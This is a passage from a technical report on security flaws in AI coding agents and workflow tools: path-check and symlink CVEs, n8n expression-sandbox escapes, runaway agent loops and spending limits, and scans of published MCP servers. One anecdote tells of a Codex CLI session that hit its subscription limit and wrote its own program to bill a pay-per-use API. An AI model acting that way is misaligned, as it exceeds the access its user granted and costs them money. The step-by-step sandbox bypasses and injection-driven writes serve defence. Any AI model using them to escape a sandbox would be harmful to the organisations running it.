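The approval prompts in Cursor and Google's Antigravity showed the link's name but not its target. In Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified `project_settings.json` as a shell configuration file, but the prompt described the change only as an edit to `project_settings.json`. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf wrote the change to disk before the user could respond, so their buttons could only undo it, and Augment showed no prompt.

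Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed their products. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but had announced no fix when Wiz published. Anthropic rejected the report as outside Claude Code's threat model, because the user had agreed to trust the directory and then approved the edit. In July, Anthropic told Wiz that a warning about links had shipped in version 2.1.32, nine days before the report. Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, for its finding, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

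Anthropic's argument is partly reasonable for a directory whose contents the user knows, but it is weak for a freshly downloaded repository, because the user can't make a real decision about a file that the prompt doesn't name. Wiz recommends that the runtime resolve links before it shows the prompt, and warn the user when the target is outside the workspace. The runtime should also check that it opens the same file it showed, because the target could easily change while the user is answering (a check-to-use race).

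### Errors and fixes side by side

| Case | Error | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Filesystem server, CVE-2025-53110 | Compared string prefixes | Version 2025.7.1 |
| Filesystem server, CVE-2025-53109 | Treated a failed link check as a new file | Version 2025.7.1 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-54794 | Compared string prefixes | Version 0.2.111 |
| Cursor, CVE-2026-50549 | Used the original path when resolution failed | Version 3.0 |
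| filesystem-mcp, CVE-2025-67366 | Checked the path before resolving links | No fixed version named |
| Mastra documentation server | Kept using a rejected path | Stop after the failure and check again in the search (recommended) |
| knowns, CVE-2026-86439 and CVE-2026-86541 | Did not confine paths to the project | Version 0.30.0 |
| Ansible Lightspeed, CVE-2026-44192 | Wrote wherever an injected instruction directed | None listed |
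| Git server, CVE-2025-68145 | Ignored the configured repository | Version 2025.12.18 |
| Git server, CVE-2025-68143 | Created repositories anywhere | Tool removed in 2025.9.25 |
| Git server, CVE-2025-68144 | Passed the model's text to Git as an option | Version 2025.12.18 |
| Git server, CVE-2026-27735 | Staged files from outside the repository | Git command line does the staging since 2026.1.14 |
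| Codex CLI, CVE-2025-59532 | Let the model choose the writable root | Root comes from the user's session since 0.39.0 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-25724 | Did not apply deny rules through links | Version 2.1.7 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-39861 | Wrote through a link made inside the sandbox | Version 2.1.64 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-55607 | Mishandled Git worktrees and links | Version 2.1.163 |
| Amazon Q Developer, CVE-2026-12958 | Wrote through a link before asking | Language server 1.69.0 |

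### Frequency and exploitation

Each of these errors reached a released product, some from large companies with security teams, but the number of records is a poor guide to how common the errors are. Claude Code appears in several rows of the table, but researchers have examined it closely and Anthropic publishes advisories for it. Wiz's findings in Augment and Windsurf have no CVE number, so a count of CVEs would miss them.

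A vendor's first judgement also affects which flaws get recorded. Anthropic marked Cyata's first report on the Git server as "informative" a day after receiving it, and reopened the case only after Cyata sent a second report demonstrating code execution. The CVE numbers followed in December 2025, almost six months after the first report.

OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) rates the severity of the link flaw in the Filesystem server at 7.3 out of 10, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) rates it at 9.6, because they use different versions of the scoring system. These scores estimate how bad an attack could be, but they don't measure how many installations are exposed.

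There is little evidence about real attacks. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* found no sign that anyone had exploited the link flaws in the six assistants. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency entered "Exploitation: none" in the CVE record for `git_init`, but it did so less than 17 hours after the record appeared, so the entry doesn't cover later attacks. A successful attack may also be hard to notice, because the log would show an ordinary tool call that opened a file.

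## Reported flaws in condition and expression evaluators

Most of the public evidence about filtered evaluators comes from one product, n8n. More than 230,000 organisations use this workflow builder, which is popular for connecting language models to company systems. Between December 2025 and September 2026, at least six researchers or teams found ways to escape its expression evaluator, several by getting around an earlier fix.

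### How n8n ran an expression

Any input field in an n8n workflow can hold an expression, which is JavaScript between double braces. Authors use expressions in conditions, and also to format a date or pick a customer's email address out of a form. Cohen (2026), in *n8n Sandbox Escape*, and Nehorai describe what the server did with one:

1. It prepared a data object that held the workflow's values and harmless stand-ins for dangerous objects. The real `process` object gives access to the machine, while its stand-in held only details such as the type of operating system.
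2. It searched the text for a forbidden pattern.
3. A library called Tournament parsed the text into a syntax tree and rewrote it. A bare name such as `process` became a lookup in the data object, so the expression got the stand-in.
4. Further filters refused property names on a blocklist, such as `constructor`. If a name would be known only when the expression ran, they added a check for that moment.
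5. n8n turned the tree back into JavaScript and ran it inside the main server process.

That process could also read the key that decrypts every password and API key stored in n8n, so anyone who escaped from the evaluator could reach every connected system. In one demonstration, Cohen and Fogel changed the stored address of an AI provider so that requests went through their own server, which read each prompt and passed it on. The workflows kept running normally, and the change survived a restart.

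Most of the escapes required an account with permission to edit workflows. Such a flaw poses little risk to someone who runs n8n alone on a private machine, unless they import a workflow somebody else wrote. The risk is much greater on a shared server. On n8n's own cloud service, Cohen's team could see internal services that other customers' workflows also depended on.

### December 2025: one property, many spellings

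GCVE's *CVE-2025-68613* (2025), published on December 19, records the first flaw. *n8n RCE(s)*, by fatihhcelik, one of the flaw's finders, traces it to the JavaScript keyword `this`. Inside an ordinary function, `this` can refer to the program's real global object. The rewriter redirected names, but `this` isn't a name, so an expression could use it to get the real `process`. n8n's fix bound `this` to an almost empty object and added three property names to the blocklist.

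Researchers soon bypassed the blocklist, because it covered only some of the many ways to access the same property in JavaScript. n8n grouped several bypasses under CVE-2026-25049.

| How the forbidden name got past the filter | What the filter had assumed |
|---|---|
| In a template literal, a string written between backticks | Anything whose type name ends in "Literal" has already been checked |
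| As an argument to a standard function that sets properties | A program reaches properties only through property syntax |
| In destructuring, a shorthand that copies properties into variables | A name that the filter can't work out is safe |
| Inside a one-item array | A property name is always a string |

Cohen's team reported the template literal bypass on December 21, and fatihhcelik found it separately. n8n released a fix within 48 hours. On December 24, Cohen's team reported the second bypass in the table, which used an ordinary function call. The filter checked the property in an expression such as `object.name` but not a function's arguments, so it missed the forbidden word when it was passed as a string.

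The security company Endor Labs reported the array bypass. According to Staicu (2026), in *CVE-2026-25049 Expression Escape Vulnerability Leading to RCE in n8n*, n8n's code declared in TypeScript that the property name had to be a string, but TypeScript's type declarations are removed before the program runs. An array containing a forbidden name isn't equal to that name, so the blocklist found no match. JavaScript then converted the array to a string and fetched the forbidden property. n8n added a type check that runs with the program.

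The flaw in the third row of the table is the easiest to avoid in a new design. The destructuring filter let an expression through when it couldn't determine a name. A filter that rejects whatever it can't interpret would have blocked this bypass, even if nobody had anticipated it.

### January and February 2026: nine fixes and a missing case

In January, n8n released version 2.4.0 with nine security fixes, including wider blocklists and protection for destructuring. Later that month, the security company JFrog published two more escapes. One of them, CVE-2026-1470, used the `with` statement, inside which the filter treated a property as an ordinary variable. n8n fixed it in versions 1.123.17, 2.4.5 and 2.5.1.

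JFrog's other finding, CVE-2026-0863, concerned the Code node, a workflow step that runs a whole Python program behind a separate filter. An attacker could bypass the filter by combining string formatting with information that newer Python versions attach to an error. The bypass worked in both of the node's modes, but the attacker's access depended on which was in use. In "Internal" mode, Python ran as a subprocess on the main n8n machine, and an attacker could take over the whole installation. In the recommended "External" mode, Python ran in its own container, and an attacker would have needed a second flaw to get beyond it.

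On February 7, Cohen and Fogel found an expression that got past all nine January fixes at once (CVE-2026-27577). It relied on spread syntax, three dots that copy an object's contents into another object. The escape happened at step 3 of the list above:

1. To decide how to treat a name, the rewriter looked at the name's parent in the syntax tree.
2. It had no rule for a name whose parent was a spread.
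3. Its default rule left the name unchanged, so `process` still meant the real object when the code ran.

The nine fixes had strengthened other checks for forbidden properties or misuse of `this`, but this expression needed neither. The TypeScript compiler can warn about a missing case, but it did not here because the parser library's type definitions omitted spread syntax from the relevant groups.

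Cohen and Fogel found the gap by listing the types of syntax the rewriter didn't handle and having a language model write test expressions for each. They estimate that such a search now takes hours instead of months. If so, developers can't rely on a long, dull language specification to keep a gap hidden.

n8n's patch of February 25 covered spread syntax and also blocked several dangerous names outright, including `process`. GCVE's *CVE-2026-27577* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.4 out of 10. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency still listed no known exploitation of it on July 27, five months after publication.

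### What "25 of 72" measures

The coverage count of 25 out of JavaScript's 72 syntax node types is the number of parent types for which this rewriter redirected a name.

*Zero Click Unauthenticated RCE in n8n* (Cohen, 2026) gives different figures for the same code. It counts more than 130 cases, of which about 30 rewrote the name and over 100 deliberately did nothing. The two accounts are roughly consistent if the first counts only the cases that rewrite something and the parser library's list of types is longer than the official one. Cohen's account also shows that n8n's developers had considered most of the unhandled types and decided they needed no rewriting, but had missed spread.

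The count doesn't show how many of the 47 remaining types are dangerous. Cohen and Fogel rated two as critical, four as high, ten as medium and 31 as low, but they based these ratings only on the syntax and confirmed an escape through just one type. Some types can't be dangerous. For example, a number contains no names, and an import declaration can't appear inside an expression.

A perfect score wouldn't make the evaluator safe either. The bypasses in the December table got past the property filter, which this count doesn't cover, and a type's rule can be wrong. The count is useful as a list of places to look for flaws, but the 35% figure is a poor guide to how likely an attacker is to find one.

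### Text that ran without an account

CVE-2026-27493, the form flaw described earlier, was more serious in one way because the attacker needed no account. A second pass evaluated text that a visitor had typed, and the person who built the form would have seen nothing that looked like code.

Combined with the spread escape, it let any visitor to such a form run commands on the server. Fixing only the escape would still have left the workflow's data exposed, along with any environment variables that expressions could access.

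CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-27493* gives two conditions for exploiting the flaw. The form had to display something an unauthenticated visitor had entered, and the field that displayed it had to begin with an equals sign, which is how n8n marks an expression. Cohen's team found over 50,000 public forms that might have been vulnerable, but fewer were probably exploitable, because it is hard to tell from an outside scan how a field is configured. Cohen scores the flaw at 9.5, which is critical, while n8n rated it "High" in its bulletin.

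Deleting the second pass was safer than adding another filter to strip expression markers from visitors' text. The function that prepares the form also no longer accepts the data it would need to evaluate anything, so a later developer can't reintroduce the flaw with one careless call.

### More escapes from July to September

The security company Security Joes tested the February patch for gaps and found another escape in July. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the rewriter had a case for arrow functions, JavaScript's short form for writing a function, but the case did nothing. When the body of an arrow function was a single name, that name kept its real meaning. To reach a forbidden property, the researchers passed its name as an argument to a standard function, much as Cohen's team had done on Christmas Eve. In February, Cohen had listed that family of functions as unchecked.

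Security Joes said that neither of the two gaps was sufficient alone and that tests covered neither. The Hacker News confirmed the gap in the rewriter by comparing the source code before and after the fix, but it did not confirm the complete attack. n8n released the fix on July 22, a week after the report, and the flaw later received the identifier CVE-2026-72765, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-72765* (2026).

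On the same day, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65591* (2026) recorded yet another way around the property check. Two later flaws turned the filter's own machinery against it:

- In CVE-2026-86076, an expression could overwrite the function that checked property names, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-86076*. All later checks then called the attacker's version.
- In CVE-2026-86083, an expression could replace a standard function that n8n used to put quotation marks around text while generating code. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-86083* explains that the text then entered the generated program as code. n8n's fix saves a private copy of the original function when the program starts.

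The filter shared an environment with the code it was meant to restrict, so that code could change parts of the filter. An interpreter that computes each result itself avoids this problem, as long as expressions can't change its functions.

### Can a syntax filter be a security boundary?

Cohen and Fogel argue that patching can't keep up with the language. Each new edition adds features, so even a team that patches every known bypass falls further behind. They conclude that the method causes the cycle of fixes and bypasses and that any team would have faced it, and they praise n8n's team for its speed. They point to two older sandboxes with the same history. Oracle deprecated Java's SecurityManager in Java 17 after years of escapes. The maintainers of vm2, a popular Node.js sandbox, abandoned it in 2023, and researchers broke it again in 2026 after it was revived.

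The n8n record supports the conclusion better than the reason given for it. Template literals, arrow functions and destructuring entered the JavaScript standard in 2015 and object spread in 2018, while `with` dates from the 1990s. n8n first appeared in 2019, after all of these, so its filter was incomplete from the start. New features played a smaller part. The last step of the February attack used a function that Node.js added in 2024 and that n8n's blocklist didn't include, and one of the later flaws used class fields, which joined the standard in 2022.

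The paper also calls the sequence of bypasses empirical proof, which is too strong. The bypasses are good evidence about n8n's design but weaker evidence about filters in general, because the many teams who found them all broke the same product, and each published escape drew more researchers to it.

Jinja2, a Python template language that the workflow tool Apache Airflow uses, has a sandbox that blocks dangerous attributes while a template runs. CVE-2024-56326 let templates bypass the sandbox by calling Python's string-formatting method indirectly. After that was fixed, CVE-2025-27516 let them reach the same method through a template feature that looks up an attribute by name. In both Jinja2 and n8n, the designers had guarded the usual way of accessing something restricted but missed a less direct one.

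### Allowlists that failed

The library expr-eval seems to show that replacing a blocklist with an allowlist doesn't always make an evaluator safe. It was built to evaluate expressions safely in JavaScript, and Cohen and Fogel class it as an allowlist evaluator. Researchers broke it in 2025 (CVE-2025-12735), and because the agent framework LangChain.js used it, the flaw reached thousands of AI applications.

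A developer who chose expr-eval did more or less what security guides recommend. The mathematics component that MITRE lists under code injection belongs to LangChain, the Python counterpart of LangChain.js, and it executed a calculation as Python code. Using a special-purpose evaluator instead is a clear improvement, but the developer then depends on how the evaluator handles the objects and functions it receives.

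SCI, an interpreter for the programming language Clojure, shows how an allowlist can fail. It runs a program using only the functions that its host permits, and by default it can't open files. Borkent, in *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe*, explains why this doesn't hold when SCI runs on JavaScript:

1. The default allowlist includes a function for reading an item from an array, which most programs need.
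2. On JavaScript, the same function reads any property of any value.
3. A program can therefore start from a plain string and follow its properties to the constructor that turns text into code.

SCI ran only the functions on its allowlist, but one of them could do more than its name suggested. Borkent's warning covers JavaScript hosts such as Node.js but not the Java platform, where most people who use SCI as a sandbox run it.

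These failures show that an allowlist is only as restrictive as the most powerful function on it, not that allowlists are a bad approach. The small condition interpreter described earlier would not be vulnerable to this attack, because it has no rule for reading properties and calls no outside functions. An evaluator with dozens of helper functions needs a review of what each one can access on the platform where it runs.

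### Filtering inside an isolated engine

Cohen and Fogel recommend running expressions where they can't reach the host program, whatever their syntax. They also recommend keeping stored credentials in a separate process, so that an escape doesn't expose them. Their example is Zapier, a workflow service that runs customers' code in isolated containers on Amazon's cloud. In 2022, researchers found a flaw caused by sharing one container among all the users in an account. The flaw did not break the container's isolation, and Zapier fixed it by giving each user a separate container.

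They still see a use for syntax filters as an additional layer, and n8n now uses the same design. In version 2.0, n8n made isolated runners the default for code that users write in the Code node. Isolation for expressions came later. Socket's *@n8n/expression-runtime*, a copy of n8n's notes from May 2026, describes an engine that runs each expression in a V8 isolate. An isolate is a separate instance of V8, the JavaScript engine in Node.js, with its own memory and no access to files or to the real `process`. n8n kept the syntax filters and runs them before the expression enters the isolate.

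An expression that gets past the filter runs in an isolate with nothing dangerous to call, and if the isolate has a flaw, the filter may stop an expression from reaching it. n8n also limits each isolate to 128 megabytes of memory and each evaluation to five seconds. These limits cut off short expressions that demand huge computations, which a syntax filter can't reliably catch.

An isolate still has to exchange data with the main program, and that connection can expose the main program's objects. GitLab's *GHSA-hx4h-vr3m-45vh* (2026) describes a flaw from July that let an expression get hold of an object in the main process and alter properties that other objects inherit from it. This caused a denial of service, which is much less serious than running commands. The suggested stopgaps, which do not replace an update, differ between flaws. For this one, the advisory reproduced in Corgea's *n8n*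 suggests turning the isolate engine off. For CVE-2026-86083, SecureLayer7 suggests turning it on, because only the old engine was affected.

### How n8n evaluates expressions now

The isolate became the server's default in version 2.35.0, according to n8n's *Expression engine*, and n8n's *Changelog* dates version 2.35 to August 18, 2026. Cohen and Fogel's paper, which appeared in September, was therefore already out of date in stating that no major workflow platform isolated expression evaluation. It describes n8n as it stood in March, and the company had largely accepted the paper's argument before it was published.

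Administrators can also choose QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine that n8n runs inside a WebAssembly sandbox. The old engine remains available under the name `legacy`, and n8n plans to deprecate it. Two groups of users may still be running it without having chosen to:

- Servers on versions before 2.35.0 use it unless an administrator has changed the setting. n8n has continued to release security fixes for its version 1 series, so some organisations have probably stayed there.
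- The workflow editor, which previews expressions in the author's browser, still uses it by default. An escape there would run in the browser and not on the server, but it could act on a page where the author is logged in. n8n strongly recommends switching the editor to QuickJS, which has been possible since version 2.41.0.

n8n's interim advice for these escapes has been to let only fully trusted people edit workflows. That advice is becoming harder to follow, because since July n8n has offered an assistant that builds workflows from a description in plain language. A language model can now write the expressions, possibly after reading web pages that an attacker controls. n8n tells users to review generated workflows before putting them into production, but a reviewer could easily overlook a single odd expression in a long workflow.

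## Reported runaway loops and the limits that frameworks ship

Runaway loops are documented mostly in bug reports, forum posts and anecdotes, whereas flaws in path checks and evaluators usually get an advisory with a version number. The two best-known stories involve losses of tens of thousands of dollars, but the largest loss in the best collection of documented cases is about $2,150.

### Two widely repeated stories

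The first story is about four agents, built with the LangChain framework, that researched market data. Rapid Flow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names an engineer, Teja Kusireddy, as the story's original author. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces the story to the blogging site Medium and then to a November 2025 report by Tech Startups.

Two of the agents got stuck asking each other for clarification. Each request looked like legitimate work, and neither agent could declare the conversation finished. The loop ran for 11 days, and the team assumed the rising cost came from new users.

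ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) lists costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 for the four weeks. These total $25,658, which leaves $21,342 of the $47,000 unexplained. If the team stopped the 11-day loop in the fourth week, it ran within the last two weeks and cost at most $24,640 by these figures.

The story was also an advertisement. GetOnStack, the company involved, was developing a platform to prevent this kind of failure, and ZenML warns readers about the promotional purpose. The retellings also differ on details, such as whether the team learned of the problem from an invoice (Anhaia) or a dashboard (Rapid Flow Automation). A named engineer's first-hand account makes the failure believable, but the $47,000 figure is poorly supported.

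Septim Labs' *The Tokenocalypse* (2026) later gave the same figure in a different story, about a $47,000 bill from 23 Claude Code agents that a financial firm left running over a weekend in 2026. The matching figure could be a coincidence, but Septim Labs doesn't identify the firm.

The second well-known story has much weaker evidence. According to freeCodeCamp, a Claude Code recursion loop cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours in July 2025. The article gives no source, user or company, and its upper figure is about three times its lower one.

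Even the lower figure implies spending $3,200 an hour. At $3 per million input tokens, the price Anhaia gives for a mid-range Claude model, that would buy about 300,000 input tokens every second. One agent could hardly use that many, so the recursion would have had to start many agents in parallel. That is possible, but the story remains anecdotal without a first-hand account.

### Incidents with better records

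*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed cases of agents exceeding their expected cost between 2023 and April 2026, each with a public report on GitHub. Khan searched the issue trackers of 21 agent projects for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 entries. The other 47 were mostly feature requests and cases where a maintainer acknowledged that a spending control was missing. A second person classified the entries independently, and the two agreed closely on which were confirmed incidents.

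Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries across 12 frameworks. The two raters agreed only moderately on causes, so the count of 27 is approximate. The largest loss, about $2,150, came from a single user's report.

The original search targeted cost problems and was bound to find some, so Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without those search terms. Twelve had at least one report that appeared to qualify. Only one person classified these reports, and many needed further checking, but they suggest that the problem isn't confined to the original sample. Neither sample shows how often deployed agents get into runaway loops.

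Khan found no case where anything prevented the overrun before a user had paid for it. This is partly a result of the method, because people have little reason to file a bug report about a loop that a limit stopped in time.

Two of Khan's entries involve compaction, in which Claude Code shortens a long conversation to fit the model's input. In one, a user spent $235 in four days. The other entry's history refers to at least ten similar reports from August to December 2025.

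A blog post about Claude Code's leaked source, *3 Lines of Code Saved Anthropic 250K API Calls Per Day*, describes a runaway loop. When compaction failed, the program retried, with no limit on attempts. Some sessions reached 3,272 failures in a row, and the post puts the total waste at about 250,000 model calls a day. The fix was to stop after three consecutive failures.

According to the blogger danyuchn, version 2.1.89, released on April 1, fixed a related loop in which the conversation filled up again immediately after each compaction and triggered another. A limit on consecutive failures wouldn't stop this loop, because each compaction succeeds. The runtime would have to limit the total number of compactions or count them toward the task's overall allowance.

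In several individual accounts from 2026, a limit existed but didn't cover all the spending, or no limit covered the repetition:

- **A second way to pay.** In July, a user gave ten sessions of OpenAI's Codex CLI a large batch of images and videos to analyse, and told them to keep working until they finished. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* reports that a session then wrote its own program to use OpenAI's pay-per-use service, at a cost of $453 in one day. The instructions had forbidden the ChatGPT website but hadn't mentioned the paid service.
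- **A schedule with no end.** The Reddit user u/procrastinator_eng told Claude Code to check some code changes every 30 minutes and forgot about it. The check ran 46 times in 26 hours. Together with another session left open, it cost roughly $6,000. A limit on steps within each check might never have applied.
- **A balance that refilled itself.** Fortune (2026) describes a chief executive, Jenkins, whose prepaid account for model use charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. A prepaid balance normally limits spending, but automatic refilling removes that limit.

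These are users' own accounts, and the losses are hard to check. But they show why an operator has to consider every way an agent can spend money. For example, a subscription limit gives little protection if the agent can also use the key to a pay-per-use account.

### Why few incidents enter the public record

Many runaway loops result from a mistake in one company's own workflow. Nobody else has to install an update, so the company has little reason to publish an advisory. A private workflow that wastes its owner's money also doesn't normally qualify for the CVE catalogue, which covers vulnerabilities in products. A loop in a published product could qualify if an outsider can trigger it to exhaust resources.

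Loops are also harder to notice than crashes. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *You can't debug what you can't see* (2026) explains that ordinary monitoring checks whether a service is running, how fast it responds and whether it returns errors. An agent that keeps asking the same question can pass all three checks.

Cost reports may arrive too late to help. The Reddit user's dashboard was several days behind and showed only a fraction of the money spent. According to danyuchn, Claude Code's usage statistics left out helper agents' tokens before version 2.1.89.

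Users who report a loop often do so in the product's support forum. In *Agent enters infinite loop re-reading the exact same file range*, a Cursor user describes an agent that read the same part of a file dozens or hundreds of times until the user stopped it. Such reports can help the vendor find a bug, but they rarely establish its cause or how many other people it affected.

Khan's catalogue has the same gap because it covers open-source projects with public issue trackers and leaves out closed products such as Cursor. Companies may well have had losses larger than $2,150 that they never disclosed. Those that do publish their losses often have something to sell, which gives them a reason to choose dramatic examples.

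Vaughan (2026) summarises Khan's catalogue inaccurately in *Token Budget Overruns*. Most of the eight causes Vaughan lists differ from those in Khan's paper. Vaughan also writes that every incident has a documented dollar loss, but Khan recorded losses only where users had reported them.

### What current limits count

Most agent frameworks can limit a loop, but they count different things and behave differently when the agent reaches the limit.

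| Product | Setting | What it counts | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain's `AgentExecutor` | `max_iterations` | Steps in one agent run | Returns a message that the agent stopped |
| LangGraph | `recursion_limit` | Steps through a workflow graph | Raises an error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | `max_turns` | Turns in one run | Raises an error |
| LiteLLM | `max_iterations` | Model calls in a session | Refuses further calls |
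| LiteLLM | `max_budget_per_session` | Dollars spent in a session | Refuses further calls |
| Codex CLI | `limit_tokens` | Weighted tokens in a session | Ends the session |

CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, has a similar step limit called `max_iter`. Khan found that operators often use such limits in place of a spending limit, although steps can differ greatly in cost.

Some limits are off by default. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from agents to model providers, applies its two limits only if the operator configures them. Codex CLI's token budget also has to be switched on. OpenAI added it in June 2026, and Vaughan reported in July that it was still under development. In LangChain, a developer can turn the limit off, and Hou and colleagues note that the documentation warns this risks infinite loops.

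Setting each limit explicitly is safer than relying on the framework's default, which can change between releases. Developers should also check what zero means, since some programs treat it as "no limit".

How a limit ends a run affects any program that uses the result. In an example from LangChain's *Cap the max number of iterations*, part of its older JavaScript documentation, the agent returns "Agent stopped due to max iterations." in the same output field as a normal answer. A workflow that doesn't check for this message could save it as the result or pass it to another agent.

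#### How LiteLLM's session limits work

LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* gives an example with a limit of 25 model calls and $5 per session. Because the gateway sits outside the agent's own code, one limit can cover several loops in that code. The gateway does the following:

1. It reads a session identifier that the agent's program sends with each request.
2. Before the call, it compares the session's count and recorded spending with the limits.
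3. After a successful call, it adds the cost to the session's total.
4. Once the session has exceeded a limit, it answers further requests with error 429, the standard web code for too many requests.

The last call can push spending over the budget, as with any limit that counts a call's cost only afterwards. In LiteLLM's example, the session stops at $5.0032.

The limits also depend on the session identifier. If the program creates a new identifier for every retry, each retry gets a new allowance. The operator can make the gateway reject requests without an identifier, but that doesn't ensure the program keeps using the same one.

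The counters expire after an hour by default. LiteLLM's documentation doesn't specify whether the hour starts with the first call or restarts with each call. If it starts with the first, a $5 session limit is a limit of about $5 an hour, and an 11-day loop could spend about $1,320. If it restarts with each call, the counter expires only when the agent goes an hour without a call, after which the job can spend another $5. The operator can lengthen the period to cover the longest task.

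### When a limit stops useful work

Developers object to low limits because such limits also stop agents that are working correctly. Khan describes how a multi-agent example in the documentation of Pydantic AI, an agent framework, failed because it exceeded its own default token limit. If the framework's developers can set the limit too low for their own example, users will probably do the same for tasks they know less well.

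A low limit does more harm if the agent can't stop cleanly. When a user asked how the OpenAI Agents SDK handles a run that reaches its turn limit, a maintainer replied, "We don't have anything amazing here right now." A user who loses an hour's work this way may raise the limit far too high or remove it. Jenkins told Fortune that many of his staff had to ask for approval when they reached their limits, while he had no limit.

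One option is to set a different limit for each kind of task. Anhaia suggests $0.50 for a customer support conversation, $5 for research that a user has approved, and $20 for each item in a background job. For Codex CLI, Vaughan suggests 50,000 tokens for automated runs and 500,000 for exploratory work.

To choose these numbers, a developer needs to know what normal tasks use. Vaughan recommends starting with a limit of twice the highest expected use, recording actual use for two weeks, and then tightening the limit. The initial limit gives some protection during the trial if the first estimate is reasonable.

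Even a loose spending limit can prevent the largest losses. Even if GetOnStack's loop cost only $24,640, it averaged about $93 an hour. At that rate, a limit of $50 per conversation would have stopped it after roughly half an hour, and a limit of $500 within six hours. The whole system had originally cost $127 a week, so either limit would probably have left enough room for normal conversations.

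Another option is to combine a generous step limit with a budget. GetOnStack also described agents that loaded whole sets of documentation for every request, which raised the input from an expected 1,000 tokens to 45,000 and the daily cost from $30 to $1,350. A budget would have caught this even if the number of requests stayed the same, when a step limit might not have.

A budget alone may not stop a loop that is cheap but harmful. If an agent spends one cent each time it emails a supplier about a missing tax number, a $5 budget allows 500 emails. The runtime needs a separate, much lower limit on the number of emails.

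## Scans of published agent code

Vulnerability records and bug reports can't show how common these flaws are, so several research teams have scanned thousands of published MCP servers and agent projects. The teams counted different things, so their results seem to contradict each other. One widely quoted figure is 82% of servers, while another scan confirmed about one flaw for every 376 repositories. None of the figures measures how many servers are vulnerable.

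Most of the scans began with static analysis, in which a program flags suspicious places in source code without running it. Some teams then ran the flagged code, and others had people read it.

### File paths: MCP-FSD

MCP-FSD, the scanner that Huang and colleagues built, started from 21,097 server listings, but most of them dropped out before the analysis.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Listings in nine registries | 21,097 |
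| Local open-source servers the team tried to start | 7,222 |
| Servers in the final set after start-up | 4,806 |
| Servers with static results | 4,292 |
| Servers with at least one finding | 2,818 |
| Findings in those servers | 10,304 |
| Confirmed cases | 150 |

About 86% of the Python servers started, but only 12% of the Rust servers did. The results therefore mainly describe Python and Node.js servers, which make up 97% of the final set.

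For the static analysis, a language model identified tools that accept a path, followed the path to the code that opens a file, and looked for a check in between. Of the findings, 36.4% had no check and 61.6% had one that MCP-FSD classed as bypassable, such as a comparison of string prefixes, a blocklist, or a link check open to a race condition. Python servers produced most of the findings with no check, and Node.js servers produced most of the findings for each kind of bypassable check. That fits the fact that the official TypeScript kit has no path-checking helper, so developers have to write their own.

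Many of the 10,304 findings are probably harmless. Judging by their tools' descriptions, only 2,131 of the 4,806 servers handled files, so at least 687 of the 2,818 flagged servers had no described file handling. Some descriptions may leave out file access, but the bypassable group also includes weak handling of URLs, and some of the URL findings can't expose a local file.

#### The three-case test

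To find out which findings were real, the team ran selected servers. For each tool, MCP-FSD first worked out which files the tool should need. A language model drafted this boundary from the server's launch settings and the tool's description and parameters, and the program added any files the server needs in order to run. MCP-FSD then put a fake credential file outside the boundary and an ordinary file inside it, and tried three things:

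1. **Attack without a sandbox.** The tool receives an argument that points to the fake credential. The attack succeeds if the tool's reply contains the planted text.
2. **Normal use with a sandbox.** The operating system now confines the server to the boundary. The tool must still be able to open the ordinary file.
3. **Attack with a sandbox.** The tool receives the same argument as in case 1, and the planted text must not appear in the reply.

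Case 1 separates a working attack from code that only looks suspicious. Case 3 shows that the sandbox stops the attack, and case 2 shows that it does not do so by breaking the tool.

All 150 confirmed cases passed this test, although for 14 of them the team accepted evidence other than the planted text, such as a changed file. A plain traversal path was enough in 144 cases (96%), and the other six needed a specially built document. An attacker would therefore rarely need more than a path that a standard check rejects.

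Bypassable checks made up a much smaller share of the confirmed cases than of the static findings. Only 38 of the 150 confirmed cases (25%) got past an explicit check in the code. One reason is that a single repository can produce many findings of the same kind. Races are also hard to trigger by sending a tool one argument, so the test probably missed some. The 61.6% figure is evidence that developers often write weak checks, but not that weak checks cause most exploitable flaws.

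The weakest part of the method is the boundary, which MCP-FSD infers. Case 1 proves that a tool returned a file from outside the inferred boundary, but the developer may have meant the tool to read it. A general file tool, for example, might legitimately have access to the whole disk. Huang and colleagues did not measure how accurate the inferred boundaries were. Developers who run the same three cases on their own servers avoid this problem because they already know the permitted root.

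The test also checks mainly for leaked file contents, so it can miss a tool that writes to the wrong place. In a separate experiment on the mcp-architect server, the team used a project identifier to write a file outside the storage directory. The reply contained no file contents, so finding this flaw required looking at the disk.

### Loops without a bound: IAL-Scan

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan to find agent loops that lack an effective bound, meaning a limit that covers the whole repeated path and that neither the model nor a tool can lift. They ran it on 6,549 Python projects that use any of eight agent frameworks and have at least one GitHub star, excluding tutorials and the frameworks themselves.

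One of their examples comes from the open-source project bisheng. Simplified, the code looks like this:

```
reason = none
while reason is none or reason is "tool_calls":
    reply  = model(messages)
    reason = reply.finish_reason
    for each call in reply.tool_calls:
        if call is a web search:
            add the reply and a tool message to messages
        else:
            break              # leaves only the inner loop
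return reply
```

The loop ends only when the model stops asking for tools. IAL-Scan analyses it as follows:

1. It extracts the parts of the program that matter to a loop: model calls, tool calls, growing data, exits and limits. Here it finds the outer loop, the model call and the growing list of messages.
2. It connects these parts in a graph, with an arrow from each part to whatever can run next. Some arrows come from the framework and not from the project's own code. In LangGraph, for example, a developer can create a loop by connecting two steps of a workflow, without writing a loop statement.
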